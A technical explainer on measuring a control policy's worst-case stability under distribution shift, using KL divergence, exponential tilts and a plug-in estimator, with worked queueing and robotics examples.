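# Estimating a control policy's worst-case stability under distribution shift from in-distribution simulations

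## Policies, simulated costs and changed environments

A control policy is a rule that maps the latest observations of a system to the next action. Such rules steer robot arms and assign patients to hospital beds. Engineers usually test a policy first in a simulator, where mistakes do little harm, and then run it in an environment that differs from the simulator in ways they have not specified.

Stability under distribution shift is meant to gauge that danger in advance. It is the smallest change in the probabilities of the simulated outcomes that would raise the policy's average cost to a limit the user has set. An analyst can estimate it from simulated runs, without data from the changed environment. *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift* (Namkoong, Ma and Glynn, 2022, revised June 2024) is the central study of how well this works.

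### A server with two queues

In queueing theory, a server is anything that works through jobs, such as a clerk or a processor. Suppose one server handles two kinds of job. An urgent job costs 3 per minute until it leaves the system and takes 4 minutes of work on average. A routine job costs 1 per minute and takes 1 minute. Each time the server becomes free, the policy picks which queue to serve next.

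Urgent-first is the wrong rule here, though it looks like the obvious one. With one job of each kind waiting, urgent-first costs 3 × 4 + 1 × 5 = 17 on average, while routine-first costs 1 × 1 + 3 × 5 = 16. The general rule, called the cμ rule, multiplies each job's waiting cost c by its service rate μ (how many such jobs the server can finish per minute) and serves the queue with the larger product. Here the product is 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 for urgent jobs and 1 × 1 = 1 for routine jobs, so routine jobs go first. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) include the cμ rule among the baselines in *QGym*, an open-source simulator for queueing policies, and cite a proof that it minimizes waiting costs when one server handles several kinds of job and costs grow in proportion to time. Other policies are less transparent. One policy in the queueing experiment of Namkoong and colleagues is a neural network that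 takes the length of each queue and the age of its oldest job as inputs and outputs the queue to serve next.

Jobs arrive at random and take random times, so a whole day is too complicated to work out by hand. A simulator works through it one event at a time. In QGym, each queue has a countdown to its next arrival, and each job in progress has a countdown to completion. The program jumps to whichever countdown ends first, adds or removes a job, draws a new random countdown and calls the policy again. Holding costs accumulate as simulated time passes. One complete pass from opening to closing time is a simulated run, or rollout, and mathematicians call its record a trajectory or sample path. The total cost of the run is the trajectory cost, R, which is random because each run has different arrivals.

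The simulator draws from a probability distribution called the nominal distribution, P. P determines how often jobs arrive and how long they take, and therefore how likely each value of R is for a given policy. People normally judge and tune policies by the average of R over many runs. Baek (2026), in *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms*, asked large language models to write scheduling algorithms, among other things. One of the best scheduling algorithms sets its own parameters by simulating a small menu of settings and keeping the one with the lowest simulated cost. The strongest model's algorithms matched or beat the best method in the source papers on almost every test problem, but Baek notes that how robust they are outside the tested families of problems is unknown.

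### Why a low simulated average is weak evidence

Now suppose the environment changes so that routine jobs take 2 minutes instead of 1, perhaps because there is a new form to fill in. For the same two waiting jobs, routine-first costs 1 × 2 + 3 × 6 = 20 and urgent-first costs 3 × 4 + 1 × 6 = 18. Routine-first used to have the lower cost and now has the higher one, which could not be seen from the old average.

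The distribution of the new environment is the shifted distribution, Q, and "distribution shift" means only that Q differs from P. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) sort methods for evaluating prediction models under a shift by what data the evaluator has, in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. With labelled data from the new environment, the evaluator can test the model directly. With unlabelled data, the evaluator has to predict its performance. With no data from the new environment, the evaluator can only study properties of the model or its training data, such as stability. The same division applies to control policies, as does their warning that no model can cope with an environment that bears no resemblance to the training environment. Anyone claiming robustness therefore has to state which shifts the claim covers and how large they may be.

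Recent robotics experiments give good evidence of how much a policy's average performance in simulation can differ from its performance in a changed environment. Vision-language-action policies take camera images and a written instruction and output arm movements, and many researchers test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*, ran seven such policies on 40 of these tasks, first unchanged and then under 22 kinds of disturbance, such as blurred images, reworded instructions and delayed commands, each at three strengths. GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA both succeeded in 95.00% of the unchanged runs, but in 57.38% and 49.67% of runs under disturbance, respectively. CogACT did slightly worse than AVA-VLA in the unchanged simulator (94.00%) but clearly better under disturbance (58.33%). A single disturbance could lower success far more than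 these averages suggest. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 92.50% of the unchanged runs but kept 0.4% of that success rate when the instruction contained distracting text.

The exact size of these drops means little, because it depends on which disturbances the benchmark's designers picked, how strong they made them and the equal weight they gave to each kind. The reordering is harder to attribute to those choices. *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (Sawada and Kasahara, 2026) argues that LIBERO scores provide little information about robustness, because policies of very different size and design all reach about 95%, including one with only 0.54 million parameters. The paper also shows that testing disturbances one at a time can miss failures that occur when they are combined. Sawada and Kasahara applied six mild disturbances singly and then together, from the same starting positions. For the VLA-JEPA policy,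 75% of the failures in the combined test came from starting positions where it had withstood all six disturbances separately.

In the robot example, if a failure costs 1 and a success costs 0, GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA have the same record of costs in the unchanged simulator, because each failed 10 of 200 runs. Any statistic computed from those costs is therefore equal for both. Statistics other than the average can only help if the cost varies by degree, as waiting costs do, so that a run that nearly failed has a different cost from one that succeeded easily.

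### What "stability" does not mean here

The term "stability" was first used in control theory, where, following the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, it describes how a system behaves after a disturbance. A hanging pendulum is stable because it swings back to rest after a push, whereas a broom balanced on its handle falls over. Strictly, Lyapunov stability only requires the system to stay close to its resting state, and a system that also returns to that state is called "asymptotically" stable. Queueing theorists use a related definition, calling a system unstable when its delays grow without limit. Baek uses this sense in reporting that one model's algorithm produced policies that failed to stabilize a small network.

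A system can pass these tests and still be fragile, in that a small change in its environment makes its performance unacceptable. Suppose a server can finish 10 jobs an hour on average and 9 arrive, with exponentially distributed service times and gaps between arrivals, as in the textbook model. The average job then spends 1/(10 − 9) = 1 hour in the system. If arrivals rise to 9.5 an hour, the average becomes 1/(10 − 9.5) = 2 hours. The system is stable in the queueing-theory sense at both arrival rates, because the queue keeps emptying, but the second average is too long for a user who can tolerate an average of at most 90 minutes.

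*Lyapunov Density Models* (2022) combines Lyapunov's approach with estimates of the training distribution to keep a learned controller in states that resemble its training data. This method is meant to prevent a shift, while the stability measure concerns how much of a shift a policy can tolerate once it happens.

### Looking at the expensive runs

Two policies can have the same average cost and very different bad days. Here are ten made-up simulated costs for each of two policies.

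| Policy | Costs of ten runs, sorted | Average | 80% quantile | CVaR, worst 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 11, 11, 12, 30, 40 | 15 | 12 | 35 |
| B | 13, 14, 14, 15, 15, 15, 15, 16, 16, 17 | 15 | 16 | 16.5 |

The 80% quantile of cost is the lowest value that at least 80% of runs do not exceed. It is 12 for policy A and 16 for policy B, so A is better by this measure. However, the quantile does not reflect how large the costs above it are, and A's would still be 12 if its worst run had a cost of 4,000. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) includes these costs by averaging over the worst fraction of runs. Here, the average over the worst two of ten runs is 35 for A and 16.5 for B.

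These differences matter under a shift because a changed environment often makes bad days more common. Suppose the combined probability of the two highest-cost days doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, and the other eight days become proportionally less likely. Policy A's average cost then rises from 15 to 20, while Policy B's rises to only about 15.4. The information needed to tell A from B was already in the upper tail of the ten runs.

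### How big is a change?

To compare shifts, one needs a measure of their size. Namkoong and colleagues use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If outcome i has probability pᵢ under P and qᵢ under Q, then

D(Q‖P) = Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ / pᵢ).

The divergence is the average logarithm of the factor by which each outcome's probability has changed, weighted by the new probabilities. It is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. It is zero when Q and P are the same and positive otherwise.

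Let P be a fair coin and Q a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Then D(Q‖P) = 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.5) = 0.109 − 0.089 = 0.020 nats. Each flip of the biased coin gives an observer 0.020 nats of evidence on average that it isn't fair, so it takes about 150 flips to build up odds of 20 to 1. Moving from the fair coin to one that lands heads 90% of the time is a shift of 0.37 nats, and moving to one that always lands heads is a shift of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Doubling the probability of the two highest-cost days in the table is a shift of about 0.105 nats.

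KL divergence is not symmetric, and it can be infinite in one direction while finite in the other. Suppose P describes a coin with two heads, so tails has probability zero. If Q gives tails even a one-in-a-million chance, the formula for the divergence of Q from P divides by zero, and the divergence is infinite. To rule this out, Q has to be absolutely continuous with respect to P, which means that any event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. This condition is easy to violate. If the simulated server never breaks down and the real one does so once a decade, the divergence of the real distribution over whole runs from the simulated one is infinite, even though the breakdown may hardly matter.

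### Two ways to ask about the worst case

With a cost and a measure of size in hand, an analyst can fix one and solve for the other.

The more established approach is to fix the size of the shift and find the cost. The worst-case mean cost is the highest average cost among all distributions within a chosen KL divergence of P, say 0.105 nats. If the ten runs in the table stand for the whole nominal distribution, it is at least 20 for policy A, because doubling the frequency of the bad days raises the average to 20 and stays within that radius. For policy B it cannot exceed 17, the cost of B's most costly run. CVaR also fixes the size of the shift but measures it differently. A's CVaR of 35 is its average cost in an environment where only the worst fifth of its days recur, which is the highest average for any group making up at least a fifth of P.

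The stability measure instead fixes a limit on the average cost and finds how large a shift is needed to reach it. If the limit is 20, a shift of 0.105 nats, or slightly less, is enough to raise policy A's average cost to that level. No reweighting of policy B's ten costs can do so, because none of them is above 17. This is reassuring about B only to the extent that the ten runs have revealed every cost B can incur, which is unlikely with so few runs.

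Namkoong and colleagues argue for fixing a cost rather than a radius, because people can name a cost they would not tolerate but hardly anyone has an intuition for nats. They call the choice of a sensible radius a longstanding open problem. In the December 2022 version of their paper, they wrote without qualification that the cost scale is easier for analysts and engineers. In the June 2024 revision, they wrote "often easier" and conceded that "no class of criteria is uniformly dominant". The softer wording seems right. Fixing the cost spares the user from choosing a number of nats at the start, but the result is still in nats, and someone has to decide whether 0.105 is large.

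That decision requires knowledge of how far environments tend to shift, as Namkoong and colleagues' own analogy shows. The case that smoking causes lung cancer became credible partly because a hidden factor would have had to be unrealistically strong to explain the association away, and judging what was unrealistic took knowledge of real hidden factors. A user without comparable knowledge of environments can still compare two policies at the same cost limit, and Namkoong and colleagues mainly use the measure to rank policies in this way.

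## The smallest shift that breaks a cost limit

Doubling the probability of policy A's two worst days, a shift of 0.105 nats, is not the only way to raise its average cost to 20. Raising only the probability of the 40-cost day, from 0.1 to 0.28, does so too, but it is a larger shift, of 0.128 nats. The stability measure is the size of the smallest shift that works. For a cost threshold y at or above the average cost under P, Namkoong and colleagues define it as

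I_y(P) = inf { D(Q‖P) : E_Q[R] ≥ y }.

Here E_Q[R] is the average cost under Q, and "inf" (infimum) means the minimum, or the value the divergences approach if there is no minimum. Q ranges over all distributions, including unrealistic ones. When y equals the average cost under P, the measure is zero, because Q = P qualifies. Raising y never lowers the measure, because it only removes candidates for Q. If y is above the highest cost possible under P, the measure is infinite, as it is for policy B at a limit of 20.

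### From all distributions to one number

Nobody can search through every Q, but a short piece of algebra reduces the problem to a search over a single number, λ. Suppose outcome i has probability pᵢ and cost rᵢ. The exponential tilt of P with strength λ ≥ 0 is the distribution Q_λ in which outcome i has probability

pᵢ exp(λrᵢ) / M(λ), where M(λ) = E_P[exp(λR)].

Dividing by M(λ), the moment generating function of the cost, makes the new probabilities add up to 1. A larger λ tilts the distribution further towards high-cost outcomes.

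Now take any distribution Q. The factor by which Q changes an outcome's probability is the factor from P to Q_λ times the factor from Q_λ to Q. The logarithm of the factor from P to Q_λ is λrᵢ − ln M(λ). Taking logarithms and averaging over Q gives

D(Q‖P) = D(Q‖Q_λ) + λE_Q[R] − ln M(λ).

The first term on the right is never negative, and a Q that breaks the limit has E_Q[R] ≥ y. Every such Q therefore satisfies

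D(Q‖P) ≥ λy − ln M(λ),

whichever λ ≥ 0 we choose. Suppose some λ makes the average cost of the tilt exactly y. With Q = Q_λ the first term vanishes and the inequality becomes an equality, so this tilt is the smallest shift that reaches the limit. The result is the dual formula

I_y(P) = sup over λ of { λy − ln E_P[exp(λR)] },

where "sup" (supremum) is the counterpart of "inf" for a maximum. Negative values of λ make no difference. Jensen's inequality gives ln M(λ) ≥ λE_P[R], so for negative λ the expression in braces is at most λ(y − E_P[R]), which is zero or less.

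The derivative of the expression in braces with respect to λ is y minus the average cost under the tilt, so the right λ makes that average equal y. The average rises with λ because its derivative is the variance of the cost under the tilt, so one can find the right λ by increasing it from zero until the average reaches y. Namkoong and colleagues derive the same formula with Lagrange multipliers. λ is the multiplier on the cost limit, so it gives how many extra nats are needed per unit of a small increase in the limit.

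For policy A at a limit of 20, treating the ten runs as the whole nominal distribution, λ is about 0.036.

| Policy A | Nominal | Two worst days doubled | Exponential tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the eight ordinary days | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.615 |
| Probability of the 30-cost day | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.158 |
| Probability of the 40-cost day | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.227 |
| Average cost | 15 | 20 | 20 |
| Shift in nats | 0 | 0.105 | 0.097 |

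The tilt is a smaller shift than doubling because it puts more of the added probability on the day with the highest cost. Its size, 0.097 nats, is I_20 for policy A.

If costs have such heavy tails that M(λ) is infinite for every positive λ, as with lognormal costs, only λ = 0 is left in the formula and the stability measure is zero at every threshold. Such a distribution contains outcomes with costs so high that making them very slightly more likely, a shift of almost zero nats, can raise the average by any amount. In intermediate cases, M(λ) is finite up to some largest λ, and the tilted average at that λ is below y. The dual formula still gives the correct value, but no single distribution attains it. Neither problem arises when costs have an upper limit and y is below the highest cost.

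### Normal, exponential and gamma costs

If costs are normal with mean μ and standard deviation s, then ln M(λ) = μλ + s²λ²/2, and we have to maximize λ(y − μ) − s²λ²/2. The maximum is at λ = (y − μ)/s², which gives

I_y = (y − μ)² / (2s²).

When a policy's cost is normally distributed, its stability is half the square of the number of standard deviations between the average cost and the limit. The smallest shift that reaches the limit moves the whole bell curve up until its mean equals the limit, without changing its width. Suppose the limit is 20. A policy with mean 15 and standard deviation 10 has a stability of 0.125 nats. A policy with mean 16 and standard deviation 4 has a stability of 0.5 nats, so it is four times as stable despite its higher average cost.

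For other distributions, the normal formula is a good approximation when y is only slightly above the average cost. Policy A has a variance of 106.2, so the formula gives 0.118 nats at a limit of 20. The true value is lower, at 0.097, because A's daily costs are skewed to the right.

Exponential costs show the effect of skewness more clearly. With rate 1 the average cost is 1, and M(λ) = 1/(1 − λ) for λ below 1. For y = 2 we maximize 2λ + ln(1 − λ). The slope, 2 − 1/(1 − λ), is zero at λ = 1/2, so

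I_2 = 2 − 1 − ln 2 ≈ 0.307 nats,

and the worst Q is an exponential distribution with mean 2. A normal cost with the same mean and standard deviation would have a stability of 0.5. At y = 3 the gap is wider, 0.90 against 2, because a normal distribution gives high costs far less probability to build on.

The gamma distribution with shape α and rate σ includes the exponential as the case α = 1. Its mean is α/σ, and M(λ) = (1 − λ/σ)^(−α) for λ below σ. Setting the slope of λy + α ln(1 − λ/σ) to zero gives λ = σ − α/y, and hence

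I_y = σy − α − α ln(σy/α).

The June 2024 revision of Namkoong and colleagues' paper appears to misprint this formula. The first constant is 1 instead of α, so the result is not generally zero when y equals the average cost, although it must be zero there. The derivation agrees with the examples in the December 2022 version, the exponential case and the chi-squared distribution (a gamma with σ = 1/2).

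The gamma case also shows how the measure depends on the length of a run. When α is a whole number, a gamma cost is the sum of α independent exponential costs, such as one from each of α jobs. If the limit is twice the average, then I_y = α(1 − ln 2), which is 0.307 nats for one job and 3.07 for ten. In both cases, the worst environment is one where each job costs twice as much on average. KL divergence adds up over independent draws, so the same change in the environment is a larger shift over a longer run. Two policies' stability values are therefore comparable only if their runs cover the same period.

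### Why looking at costs covers the whole environment

The calculation above uses only costs, but it also covers changes in the environment (such as different arrivals, longer jobs or noisier sensors), provided that the policy is deterministic. A deterministic policy always takes the same action after the same observations.

Let ω be a complete record of the outside randomness in a run. In the queueing example, ω contains every arrival time and the length of every job. A deterministic policy gives each ω a single cost, R(ω). The derivation didn't require the outcomes to be costs, so it still holds if pᵢ is the probability of the i-th record and rᵢ is the cost of running the policy on it. Any distribution Q over records that raises the average cost to y therefore satisfies D(Q‖P) ≥ λy − ln M(λ). Here M(λ) is the average of exp(λR), which is the same whether we average over records or over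 costs. Tilting the probabilities of the records by exp(λR(ω)), with λ chosen as before, makes the bound an equality.

So no shift of the simulator's randomness smaller than I_y can raise the policy's average cost to y, and one shift of that size does (leaving aside the exceptional distributions above). This limit also applies to shifts that introduce new correlations, such as long jobs arriving in bursts, as long as those combinations have nonzero probability under P.

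This detail can drop out because the KL divergence between two distributions over records is the sum of two parts: the divergence between the resulting distributions of cost, and the average divergence among records that have the same cost. Suppose a day can cost 30 because the morning was crowded or because one job took hours. A shift that made crowded mornings more common and very long jobs less common, with the total probability of a 30-cost day unchanged, would increase the divergence without raising the average cost. The tilt multiplies the probability of both kinds of day by the same factor, so the second part is zero.

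Bachoc, Gamboa and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Machine Learning Models using Entropic Variable Projection*, proved a version of this for data sets. Given n observations, each with inputs, a true output and a model's prediction, they find the weights closest in KL divergence to equal weights that give some function of the observation a chosen average. These weights are an exponential tilt in that function. Because the method changes only the weights, it creates no impossible combinations of inputs. With simulated runs as the observations and cost as the function, this is the calculation for policy A.

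Policies can be compared by their stability when the same arrivals and job lengths drive them. If one policy has a stability of 0.1 nats and another 0.3, some shift of 0.1 nats brings the first to the cost limit, while every shift below 0.3 nats leaves the second under it. These are worst cases, and the worst shift is usually different for each policy. One policy may be most vulnerable to crowded mornings and the other to long jobs. In an environment 0.4 nats away, the policy with the higher stability could therefore be the only one to break the limit.

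In the June 2024 version of their paper, Namkoong and colleagues contrast their measure, which concerns only the cost, with methods that limit the KL divergence of the joint distribution of all the data. The two approaches give the same numbers for a fixed deterministic policy and a shift that may affect all of the outside randomness.

### Policies that act at random

Some policies choose their actions partly by chance. Suppose a policy tosses a fair coin before each run and uses a method that costs 10 on heads and one that costs 20 on tails, whatever the environment. Its average cost is 15 in every environment, so no shift in the environment can raise it to a limit of 18. But the formula gives a stability of just 0.193 nats, because it treats the coin's odds as something the environment can change, and a shift of that size would make tails come up 80% of the time, raising the average cost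 to 18.

Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2023), in *The s-value*, provide the correction, although they were working on statistical estimates and not on control. They consider shifts that change the distribution of some variables and leave everything else, given those variables, as it was. The smallest such shift is a tilt in the conditional average. For a policy that randomizes, let r(ω) be its average cost on record ω over its own random choices. Its stability is then

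sup over λ of { λy − ln E_P[exp(λr(ω))] }.

This requires the policy's coin tosses to be independent of ω, which is normally true because a random number generator produces them. By Jensen's inequality, the corrected value is never smaller than I_y. The uncorrected measure is therefore conservative for a single policy, but it can understate a randomizing policy's robustness relative to a deterministic one. To estimate r(ω), one can replay the same arrivals and job lengths several times with fresh coin tosses and average the costs.

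### The inverse: worst-case mean cost

Someone who prefers to fix the size of the shift can use the same algebra. Let ρ be the largest shift allowed, in nats, and write θ for the strength of the tilt. Rearranging the identity for D(Q‖P) shows that every Q within ρ of P has

E_Q[R] ≤ (ρ + ln M(θ)) / θ for every θ > 0.

Minimizing the right-hand side over θ gives the worst-case mean cost, which is the mean cost under the tilted distribution whose divergence from P equals ρ.

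The same tilts solve both problems. As the strength of the tilt grows from zero, its divergence from P and its average cost rise together, tracing a curve. The stability measure is the curve's divergence, in nats, at a given cost, and the worst-case mean cost is its cost at a given divergence. Between the average cost under P and the highest possible cost, the two are inverse functions. For policy A, a cost limit of 20 corresponds to 0.097 nats, and a shift of 0.105 nats corresponds to a worst-case mean cost of about 20.2. Each policy has one such curve, but two analysts can still rank two policies differently if the policies' curves cross.

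Finance has its own name for the worst-case mean cost. Ahmadi-Javid (2012), in *Entropic Value-at-Risk*, introduced a risk measure which Ahmadi-Javid and Fallah-Tafti (2017), in *Portfolio Optimization with Entropic Value-at-Risk*, write as

EVaR at confidence level 1 − α = inf over θ > 0 of (1/θ) ln(M(θ)/α).

Since ln(M(θ)/α) = ln M(θ) − ln α, this is the worst-case mean cost with ρ = −ln α. For a normally distributed cost, the paper's formula gives μ + s√(−2 ln α). Solving ρ = (y − μ)²/(2s²) for y gives μ + s√(2ρ), which is the same when ρ = −ln α.

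Entropic value at risk originally came from Chernoff's inequality, by which the probability that a cost reaches t is at most M(θ)exp(−θt), for any θ > 0. Setting this bound equal to α, solving for t and choosing the θ that makes t smallest gives the formula above. The result is always at least as high as the corresponding CVaR, because the shift CVaR uses is one of those that entropic value at risk allows. For example, letting only the worst fifth of days recur is a shift with a KL divergence of ln 5, or 1.61 nats, which is the limit for entropic value at risk at the same level. For policy A, CVaR at this level is 35 and entropic value at risk is about 37.

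Unlike CVaR, the entropic measure also depends on the costs of ordinary days, and the stability measure therefore does too. Ahmadi-Javid and Fallah-Tafti give an example in which all costs below a quantile can fall by any amount without changing CVaR. If each of policy A's eight ordinary days cost 5 less, its CVaR for the worst fifth would still be 35, but I_20 would rise from 0.097 to 0.21 nats, because the average would start further from the limit. This sensitivity seems right for a limit on average cost, but it may be wrong for a user who cares only about bad days, since low costs on ordinary days can offset very high costs on bad ones.

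The stability measure is often easier to write down than the entropic value at risk. For exponential costs with rate 1 and a cost limit y, it is y − 1 − ln y. Finding the entropic value at risk means setting this expression equal to the size of the shift and solving for y, which has no elementary solution. *Properties of the entropic risk measure EVaR in relation to selected distributions* uses the Lambert function to calculate entropic value at risk for exponential, gamma and several other distributions.

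### Where the measure came from

The Swedish mathematician Harald Cramér studied I_y in 1938, long before it was used to test policies, as a measure of how unlikely a run of bad luck is. If P does not change, the probability that the average cost of m independent runs reaches y is roughly exp(−m·I_y). Probabilists call I_y the rate function. The approximation is accurate only in the exponent, and only for large m. For 20 exponentially distributed costs with rate 1, the formula gives a probability of 0.0022 that the average reaches 2, whereas the exact probability is about 0.00018.

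The stability measure gives the same number as Cramér's theorem, even though the theorem is about luck in an unchanged environment, because a long series of runs that happens to average y typically looks like draws from the exponential tilt. The number of nats also determines roughly how long the shift would take to detect. By the earlier reasoning about the biased coin, an observer of policy A's worst environment at a limit of 20 would need about 31 days of costs to reach odds of 20 to 1 that something had changed. For the exponential cost with a limit of 2, it would take about 10 days.

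For the dual formula, Namkoong and colleagues cite a 1976 paper by Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan on the long-run behaviour of random processes, as do Gupta and Rothenhäusler. In the December 2022 version of the central paper, Namkoong and colleagues wrote that they "propose and analyze" the stability measure. In the June 2024 version, they wrote only that they analyze it, and credited the proposal to Lemaître and colleagues and to Bachoc and colleagues.

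That credit is generous. *Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis* (Lemaître, Sergienko and colleagues, 2012) studies computer models of industrial hazards, such as a flood model used to decide how high a dyke should be. It changes the mean of one uncertain input, such as the river's flow rate, and picks the new distribution of that input closest to the old one in KL divergence, which is an exponential tilt. It then reweights the existing simulations to see how much the probability of failure changes. The stability measure instead fixes the mean of the output and reports the divergence. Bachoc and colleagues come closer, since their theorem can also fix the mean of a prediction error, but they use it mainly to plot how a classifier's error rate changes with the mean of an input. Both papers use the tilt, but neither uses its size to score a system.

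Gupta and Rothenhäusler use the smallest shift to define a score called the s-value, which is the exponential of minus the smallest KL divergence that brings a statistical quantity to zero. If the quantity is the average of R − y, the s-value is exp(−I_y), so it runs from 0 to 1 and values near 1 indicate fragility. Policy A has an s-value of 0.91 at a limit of 20. In one application, they examine how much the mix of participants in a 1970s employment programme would have to change before the programme's estimated average effect on earnings disappeared.

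Devaux and Egami built a library of reference stability values from survey data sets and recommended s-value thresholds based on how much data sets actually differ between settings. A similar library for hospital queues or robot workcells would give an engineer some basis for judging whether 0.097 nats is a large shift.

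## Computing the measure from simulated runs

Policy A's ten costs have so far stood in for the whole nominal distribution. In practice they would be a sample from P, and the same formula applied to a sample gives only an estimate. Namkoong and colleagues call it the plug-in estimator, because the sampled costs take the place of P in the dual formula. For n simulated runs with total costs R₁, …, Rₙ and a cost threshold y, it is

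Î_y = sup over λ ≥ 0 of { λy − ln[(1/n) Σ exp(λRᵢ)] }.

The estimator was in use before it was applied to policies. Duffy and Williamson (2015), in *Estimating large deviation rate functions*, trace it to work on telecommunications traffic and note that physicists independently developed a similar one for free energy. They also prove that the estimated function converges in probability to the true one as n grows, whatever distribution the independent samples come from.

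### The algorithm

1. Simulate n independent runs of the same length and record the total cost of each.
2. If the average cost is y or more, return zero. If every cost is below y, return infinity.
3. Otherwise, pick a small positive λ and double it until the tilted average, Σ Rᵢ exp(λRᵢ) / Σ exp(λRᵢ), exceeds y.
4. The right λ now lies between zero and this value. Keep halving the interval, each time retaining the half in which the tilted average crosses y.
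5. Put the final λ into the expression in braces.

Each step of the search computes one exponential per run, so the search takes a few seconds at most, even with 100,000 runs. Nearly all the computing time goes into the simulations.

An analyst who wants the stability at many thresholds can skip the search by using a method that Rohwer, Angeletti and Touchette (2014) describe in *Convergence of large deviation estimators*. The analyst chooses a value of λ, computes the tilted average a, and records λa − ln[(1/n) Σ exp(λRᵢ)] as the estimate for the threshold a. Repeating these steps for a list of λ values traces the whole curve.

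For example, policy A's tilted average is 22.4 at λ = 0.05 and 31.1 at λ = 0.1, so the λ at which it equals the limit of 25 lies between those two values. At λ = 0.075 the average is 27.1, which is too high, and halving the interval a few more times gives λ = 0.0638.

| Cost of the run | Weight before | exp(λ(R − 40)) | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.100 | 0.130 | 0.048 |
| 9 (two runs, each) | 0.100 | 0.138 | 0.051 |
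| 10 (two runs, each) | 0.100 | 0.147 | 0.054 |
| 11 (two runs, each) | 0.100 | 0.157 | 0.058 |
| 12 | 0.100 | 0.168 | 0.062 |
| 30 | 0.100 | 0.528 | 0.195 |
| 40 | 0.100 | 1.000 | 0.369 |

The third column adds up to 2.712 over the ten runs, and dividing each entry by that total gives the new weights. The logarithm of the average of exp(λR) is 40 × 0.0638 + ln(2.712/10) = 1.247. The estimate is therefore 0.0638 × 25 − 1.247 = 0.348 nats.

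The table uses exp(λ(R − 40)) and not exp(λR) to prevent numerical overflow. Standard double-precision arithmetic cannot hold exp(710), and costs in the queueing experiment of Namkoong and colleagues average around 2,000, so a search that tried λ = 1 would fail at once. The remedy is to take out the largest exponent first:

ln[(1/n) Σ exp(λRᵢ)] = λR_max + ln[(1/n) Σ exp(λ(Rᵢ − R_max))].

Every exponent on the right is zero or negative, and at least one is zero, so the sum lies between 1 and n. Some terms may round to zero, but this doesn't meaningfully change the sum. *Planning under Noise with Neural Operators* (2026) uses the same shift to estimate logarithms of this kind.

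### Why λ must not be negative

In both versions of their paper, Namkoong and colleagues write the estimator with a search over all real λ. This is harmless when the average cost is below y, but a sample's average cost can exceed y, either by chance or because the policy's true average does.

Policy A's average of 15 already exceeds a limit of 12, so its stability at 12 should be zero. An unrestricted search instead settles at λ = −0.04 and returns 0.052 nats, the size of the shift that would bring the average down to 12. This error grows as a policy's average rises further above the limit, so a ranking based on the unrestricted search could put the worst policy first.

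### The ceiling at log n

The estimator can't return just any number. The average of exp(λR) over the sample is at least exp(λR_max)/n, since that is the contribution of the most expensive run alone. Hence

λy − ln[(1/n) Σ exp(λRᵢ)] ≤ ln n + λ(y − R_max).

If y is at or below the highest sampled cost, the last term is zero or negative and the estimate cannot exceed ln n, which is 2.3 nats for ten runs and 11.5 nats for 100,000. If y equals the highest sampled cost and only one run had that cost, the estimate approaches ln n as λ grows. The corresponding shift puts all the probability on that run.

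Once y passes the highest sampled cost, the expression in braces grows without bound as λ increases, and the estimate jumps from ln n to infinity. The true measure has no such jump unless P has a highest cost. Suppose 1,000 costs are drawn from the exponential distribution with mean 1 and the highest is 7.5, about what one would expect. At y = 7.5, the estimate is 6.9 nats but the true stability is 4.5. At y = 7.6, the estimate is infinite but the true stability is 4.6. A report should therefore give an infinite estimate as "no run out of 1,000 reached this cost", together with the highest sampled cost.

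The ceiling has a counterpart in the theory of importance sampling, which uses draws from one distribution, P, to estimate averages under another, Q. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that this takes roughly exp(D(Q‖P)) draws. The plug-in estimator also reweights runs from P to imitate the worst-case environment, so estimating a stability of I nats takes about exp(I) runs, and n runs are enough for shifts of up to about ln n nats. The rule gives only an order of magnitude. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) points out that Chatterjee and Diaconis's theorems are more precise than the single threshold in their abstract, because they allow a margin that depends on how much the logarithm of the density ratio varies from draw to draw.

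### How many runs still count

Well below the ceiling, a few expensive runs already decide the result. The usual gauge is the effective number of runs, 1/Σwᵢ², where the wᵢ are the weights after tilting. It equals n when all weights are equal and 1 when a single run has all the weight. For policy A it falls quickly:

| Limit y | λ | Weight of the 40-cost run | Estimate in nats | Effective number of runs |
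|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 10 |
| 20 | 0.036 | 0.23 | 0.097 | 8.1 |
| 25 | 0.064 | 0.37 | 0.348 | 5.1 |
| 35 | 0.133 | 0.71 | 1.29 | 1.9 |
| 40 | grows without limit | 1.00 | 2.30 | 1 |

When n is large, the effective number of runs is close to n·M(λ)²/M(2λ), which simplifies to n·exp(−2I) for normally distributed costs. In that case, 100,000 runs give an effective number of about 37,000 at a stability of 0.5 nats, 1,800 at 2 nats and 34 at 4 nats. The effective number falls to 1 at 5.8 nats, half the ceiling of 11.5, so the estimator can return values between 5.8 and 11.5 that depend on only a handful of runs.

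Rohwer and colleagues call the final stage of this collapse the linearization effect. When λ is large enough, the run with the highest cost dominates the sum, and the estimated logarithm becomes a straight line in λ whose slope is that run's cost. If costs have no upper limit, this line is an artefact of the sample. Ordinary error bars fail earlier, from about half the λ at which linearization begins. Between those two points, they recommend splitting the runs into batches and measuring how much the estimate varies between them. Smaller batches have a lower ceiling and a larger bias, though, and the spread between batches does not measure the bias they share. They conclude that once linearization begins, the sample contains no useful information about the true function.

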